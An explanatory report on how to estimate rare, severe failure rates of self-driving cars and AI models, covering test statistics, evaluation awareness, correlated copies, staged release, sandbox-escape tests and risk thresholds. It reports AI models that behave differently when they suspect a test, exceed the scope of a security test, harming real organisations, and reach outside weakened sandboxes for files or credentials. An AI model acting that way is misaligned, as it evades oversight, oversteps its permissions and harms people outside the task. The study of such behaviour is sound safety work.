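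If the test drive has no deaths, the least favourable case puts the remaining 10% just above the human rate. The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe. A clean run is likelier for a safe car than for a dangerous one, so each mile without a death improves the odds. For 95% confidence they must reach 19 to 1, an improvement by a factor of 2.1:

| Confidence before testing | Starting odds | Improvement needed | Miles without a death |
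| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.1 times | 69 million |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 171 times | 476 million |

The assessor with strong prior evidence needs a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, while the doubtful assessor needs considerably more. But testing only raises the first assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, so most of that confidence comes from the earlier evidence. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses used to support claims of very low accident rates often turn out to be wrong.

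Zhao and colleagues also apply the method to updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no testing. At 99% certainty it needs 19 million miles, and at 80%, 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the assessor had direct evidence about the old design, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. Given Waymo's experience with school buses, a developer would need good evidence to claim 99% certainty.

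The same problem arises when a system's surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. If we are 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe.

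*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that poor failure records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively. Its example is a monitor that can brake unnecessarily or miss a real danger, and a log that counts its failures without recording which kind occurred.

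### Minor crashes and simulated miles

Crashes are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will protect people in driverless cars too. About a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied on the same mailing list that this holds only if the cars meet the same conditions as often as the human drivers they are compared with.

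Minor crashes predict deaths only if a crash is as likely to be fatal with a machine driving as with a person. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and about one death for every 174 crashes. A self-driving car with half as many crashes but one death for every 50 would cause 1.9 deaths per 100 million miles, 74% more than human drivers. For Waymo, injury crashes seem to understate the reduction in deaths, since the reduction is even larger for serious crashes, but this is based on only three serious crashes.

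Simulation can supply far more miles than road testing. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated over 10 billion miles, about 36 times the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but point out that this leaves doubt about the simulator and the program that judges each result. If there is a 10% chance that the simulator omits a hazard that would put the car's error rate over the limit, no number of simulated miles can raise confidence above 90%. Real driving can reduce that doubt by showing whether the simulator predicts what happens on the road.

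### Forecasting from near-failures

The rule of three treats every trial without a failure alike, even if some came close to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the near-failures to predict what will happen when a model answers many more queries than its developers tested:

1. Draw a sample of test queries from the same source as the queries in use.
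2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Developers can calculate p from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many responses to the same query.
3. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share of queries above ψ) = a·ψ + b.
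5. Set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ. Converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises.

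Suppose, with invented figures, that the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Written as a power of ten, the probability's exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the straight-line trend continues, the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000, even though the tests may not have produced any bad responses.

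Small probabilities also add up over many queries. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000, or up to 500,000 for the combined risk. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

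| Result | Ten highest scores | Log-normal curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error for the riskiest query, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts for the riskiest query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the combined risk from 1,000 queries, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. The figure was 86% when the team used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average.

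These forecasts can warn a developer about a behaviour that testing has not yet produced, which the rule of three can't do. But their average error of 1.3 powers of ten, a factor of 20, makes them too imprecise to show that a system meets a strict limit. With only ten scores, another sample of queries could also give a noticeably different line. The experiments extended to at most a thousand times the size of the test sample, while popular models answer billions of queries. Jones and colleagues also assume that users will keep sending the same kinds of queries, but attackers change theirs when an attempt fails.

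### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves in tests as it does in use, but a language model may notice signs of a test and respond differently. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

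Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its rate of misbehaviour. But if it suspected a test in 960 of them, and suspicion improves its behaviour, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The bound from those 40 is 7.5%, 25 times as high. Running more tests of the same kind helps only if the model really suspected nothing in those 40, and the lack of any stated suspicion doesn't prove that. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of unofficial notes on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's internal activity indicated unspoken suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from one set of tests.

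The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. The model may also suspect tests during ordinary work, which would make tests that arouse suspicion more like real use than they seem. Suspicion can even make behaviour worse. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told it was in a simulation, and it discounted evidence that the systems it was attacking were real.

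More realistic tests help only up to a point. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of research assistant at an AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026*, models could barely distinguish records from UK AISI's simulated workplace from records of real use. Any remaining suspicion of being tested therefore comes from the task itself, and a convenient opportunity for sabotage may look like a test however realistic the workplace is.

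To interpret a test that found no failures, testers need to know how often the model suspects during real use that it is being tested, and whether its behaviour changes when it does. They can also count failures in real use, starting with a small release, but any failure found this way may already have harmed someone.

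## Failures that cannot be corrected afterwards

Counting failures in real use is a sensible way to learn about a system only if people can recover from those failures. A developer can let a chatbot give a thousand wrong train times before retraining it, because users will lose little, but waiting for failures would be unacceptable with a system that could disable a power grid.

### Low and high stakes

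*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. They then care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. In a high-stakes situation, a single decision can do lasting harm before developers retrain the system.

When the stakes are low, developers don't have to foresee difficult cases. A system that meets new users or new places may do badly for a while, but training on the new cases corrects it, and the total cost of the delay is small. Christiano expresses this as a bound. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions the system makes before training catches up, and T the total number of decisions. Compared with a system that always behaves as intended, the goal is

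total shortfall ≤ constant × ρ·k·√T

The shortfall per decision then shrinks as 1/√T. Suppose a bad suggestion costs at most $1, training lags 1,000 suggestions behind, and the constant is 1. The bound is 10 cents per suggestion after 100 million suggestions and one cent after 10 billion. If a single decision could instead cost $10 billion, the bound after 10 billion decisions would be $100 million per decision, which offers no protection. Christiano notes that the bound is useful only if ρ·k, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

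Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simple training problems, but Christiano relies on a heuristic argument for neural networks. The low-stakes assumption also rules out AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or take resources from people. Even under this assumption, things could go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

Iterative correction depends on the same assumption. In the simplest model of exposure, developers repair each failure type after its first occurrence, so each type does its harm once. With 1,000 types that cost $10,000 each, the harm adds up to $10 million however long the system runs. If one of those types costs $100 billion instead, the total is about 10,000 times as high, even though the failure rate falls just as fast. Repairing that type after it occurs can prevent a repeat, but it can't undo the first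 $100 billion loss.

### Rare failures at scale

If people use a system a billion times a day, a failure that happens in one of ten million uses will happen about 100 times a day. This is tolerable if the failure is a wrong train time. For a severe failure, even a much lower rate may be too high. A failure in one of a trillion uses would happen about once every 2.7 years, with a 31% chance of at least one in any year.

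The developer would need a failure rate of one in 36 trillion uses to bring that yearly chance down to 1%. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would require about 109 trillion uses without a failure, which would take 300 years at a billion uses a day. Even then, the results would be weak evidence if the model had detected that it was being tested.

### Copies that fail together

An average rate also leaves out how many failures happen at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each employ someone to check software for malicious code, and each checker independently misses 1% of attacks. A typical attack gets past about 10 companies and hardly ever past more than 20. If the companies instead all use copies of one model that misses the same 1% of attacks everywhere, 99 attacks out of 100 fail at every company and the other one succeeds at all 1,000. The average is still 10 companies per attack,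 but the attack that succeeds everywhere leaves no unharmed companies to help the others recover, as about 990 could in the first case.

Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, because they receive different instructions and some of their output is random. If c is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, n copies spread the risk about as well as

n/(1 + (n − 1)·c)

independent people. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 copies are equivalent to about 10 people.

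Records of AI agents in security tests suggest that failures do cluster. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of one test in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million other transcripts and found only the four serious incidents it already knew of, all from tests that the same outside partner had built. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts contained possible signs of internet access, so most of the models had no opportunity to do such harm. Even among these, however, the rate was about one in 2.3 million. An average over many situations does not show that a model may fail a fifth of the time in one of them, and thousands of copies could meet that situation on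 the same day.

Buying models from several companies may help less than it seems. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people its actions would affect were simulated too. It often went ahead even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

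Machine-learned systems have the advantage that a repaired model can replace every faulty copy within days, whereas a driver who learns from a crash teaches nobody else.

### Learning through gradual release

OpenAI has argued for years for iterative deployment, in which developers release increasingly capable systems in steps and learn from how people use them. No laboratory can foresee every use, and releasing in steps means that early mistakes happen while the systems are still too weak to do much damage. It also gives governments and companies time to adapt. A developer that kept its work secret until it judged a system safe would have no such experience when it released something far more powerful.

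In Christiano's formula, gradual release lowers k because the system makes fewer decisions before developers can respond. It lowers ρ only if the early versions are weaker or have fewer permissions. Suppose a new version handles 1% of a billion daily uses for 30 days, or 300 million uses. A failure that happens once per ten million uses will occur about 30 times. A failure that happens once per trillion uses has a 0.03% chance of occurring, and a single occurrence would be as harmful as it would be after a full release.

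The argument for gradual release is stronger when minor failures have the same causes as severe ones, since developers can then fix those causes in time. Critics answer that a more capable model can do new kinds of harm, so the first severe failure may come before developers have any data that would help them prevent it. *Overview*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that the rate of destructive actions in tests fell from 25% to 0.8% in two generations. Anthropic still considered this the model with the greatest alignment risk, because a more capable model's rare failures can be more severe. A 31-fold drop in the failure rate leaves the expected harm unchanged if the average failure does 31 times as much damage.

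Competition could also make the possible failures more severe from one release to the next. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz expects companies to remove people from decisions once those people no longer contribute, and to give AI systems more and more authority because each step brings a local benefit. The worst possible failure could then keep getting worse even if a developer followed a careful release plan for every model.

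Gradual release therefore works well for finding common failures but poorly for rare, severe ones. Developers can also lower ρ directly by making more of a system's actions reversible. An agent can keep backups, delay deletions for a day and ask a person before taking any irreversible step. If one action in 10,000 is irreversible, a billion actions a day produce 100,000 approval requests, enough to occupy 500 reviewers handling 200 each. Human approval protects people only if the software recognises which actions are irreversible, and it does little against harm that builds up in small steps.

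### Provoking failures before release

Another way to avoid waiting for a severe failure is to provoke it where it can do no harm. An early attempt was *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022). They trained a filter to block text in which somebody got injured, then paid people to find injuries that it missed and trained it on those as well. The time searchers needed to find a new miss then roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool to help them and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The filter did as well as before on ordinary text.

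This was progress, but a determined person could still defeat the filter in under an hour. If every further round of training doubled the time needed to defeat it again, 12 more rounds would raise that time from 26 minutes to about a working year. Nothing in the experiment shows that the doubling would continue, and training on failures that testers can think of may not prevent others. Ziegler and colleagues called for better ways to measure very high reliability.

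### What makes 3.1% acceptable

Anthropic now provokes a different kind of failure, in which an agent escapes its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which an agent gets a routine task inside a sandbox that testers have deliberately weakened, with something that would help with the task placed outside. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, the test has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, and each flawed sandbox sits inside a secure one that protects real systems. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never permit the agent to leave.

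In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated the risk of dangerous misaligned behaviour as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that the model used files or credentials from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The later Siren results that 杨 reports are lower, at 0.6% to 1.6% for the newest models and 25.8% for Mythos 5, possibly because they count only uses without a reasonable justification. The newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

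The testers arranged both the hole in the boundary and the temptation to use it, so the rate in such a test cannot be taken as the rate in real use. Suppose, with invented figures, that one task in 100,000 offers both and that agents carry out a billion tasks a day. At 3.1%, they would cross the boundary in about one of every 3.2 million tasks, or 310 times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what they do outside it. Reading a configuration file 310 times a day would be a nuisance, but one irreversible attack a year could be a disaster.

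Describing the sandbox and its rules in the model's instructions reduced how often models reached outside it by 68% to 96%, according to 杨. When Anthropic combined this with two other safeguards, the rate of unjustified use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for five other models. By the rule of three, even zero failures in 1,700 scenarios would be compatible with a true rate of almost 0.2%.

Anthropic's judgement rests on more than the rate. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that a model was willing to perform misaligned actions in order to complete difficult tasks, but did not think this significantly raised the risk of seriously harmful ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the argument as a chain of claims, including:

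- The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, as Christiano's distinction would suggest. The 3.1% figure is relevant mainly to the first claim. The other two claims concern faults that this test might never reveal, particularly because awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the 43% figure.

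The history of the ratings confirms that the measured rate does not determine them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk from the models of summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its report on Mythos 5 because its summary gave the risk as "low" where the assessment gave it as "very low". By September, the rating was "low", and Anthropic cited uncertainty from recent incidents. Mythos 5, with a measured rate of 39%, thus began with a better rating than Mythos 5.2 received with a rate of 3.1%.

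The change is defensible because the incidents showed that Anthropic had been too confident, and because newer models can do more harm. Its safeguards had also proved less reliable than it thought. A gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse went unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report. But an outsider can't tell what result would have led to a rating above "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the rating and thinks most such decisions turn out well, but still describes marginal ones as "a function of vibes".

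### Safety cases and a halt system

OpenAI wants developers to rely more on written arguments to show that their systems are safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

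A safety case makes the reasoning behind a safety claim easier to challenge, but somebody still has to decide which risks are unacceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), for example, uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk.

OpenAI has also shortened the time in which a failure can spread. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training runs have no internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the network. A research model's output stops within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

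In 35 seconds, 10,000 copies of a model can do a combined 97 hours of work. The halt system is still a large improvement over a shutdown that takes hours, if somebody notices the problem quickly. It can't undo actions the model has already completed, such as sending stolen data to an outside server.

### Putting a number on acceptable risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose that developers state how much risk they will accept, as other dangerous industries do. The companies that had set limits by then had based them on a model's capabilities. A risk threshold instead limits the probability of a given amount of harm.

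In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that its model Astra was the first to reach the company's "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity, because with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Reaching the threshold triggers stronger safeguards, but the threshold doesn't measure how likely a disaster would be with those safeguards in place.

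A company can apply a risk threshold directly, by comparing it with an estimate of the model's risk, or indirectly, by using it to work out which capabilities require which safeguards. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 50 people. If ten groups a year would attempt one, and a new model would give each a 1% chance of success, the annual risk without safeguards is about 10%. To meet the limit, the safeguards have to stop 99.9% of attempts. Koessler and colleagues recommend the indirect route for now, because risk thresholds rest on clearer principles but capabilities are easier to measure. They think regulators should eventually set the limits.

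The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to decide in advance which serious risks they will accept, using measurable tiers, but each company writes its own tiers and may base them on capabilities. OpenAI has published a framework that explains how its practices fit the code and a similar Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. This definition sets a minimum severity but doesn't limit how probable such an incident may be.

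The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) assigned rough probabilities to six premises and estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. A year later, the estimate had risen to more than 10%. Errors compound when guesses are multiplied, so if each of six factors is 50% too high, their product is about 11 times too high. A company that wants to release a model could also choose guesses that keep the estimated risk under the limit.

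These are good reasons not to let a calculated probability decide a release by itself. Companies that avoid numbers still have the problem, because a rating of "low" also depends on a judgement of probability, and readers can't tell whether it means 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. A rough estimate can also be enough for a decision. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and experts' estimates range from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000, the experts disagree by a factor of 50, but all their estimates are above the limit.
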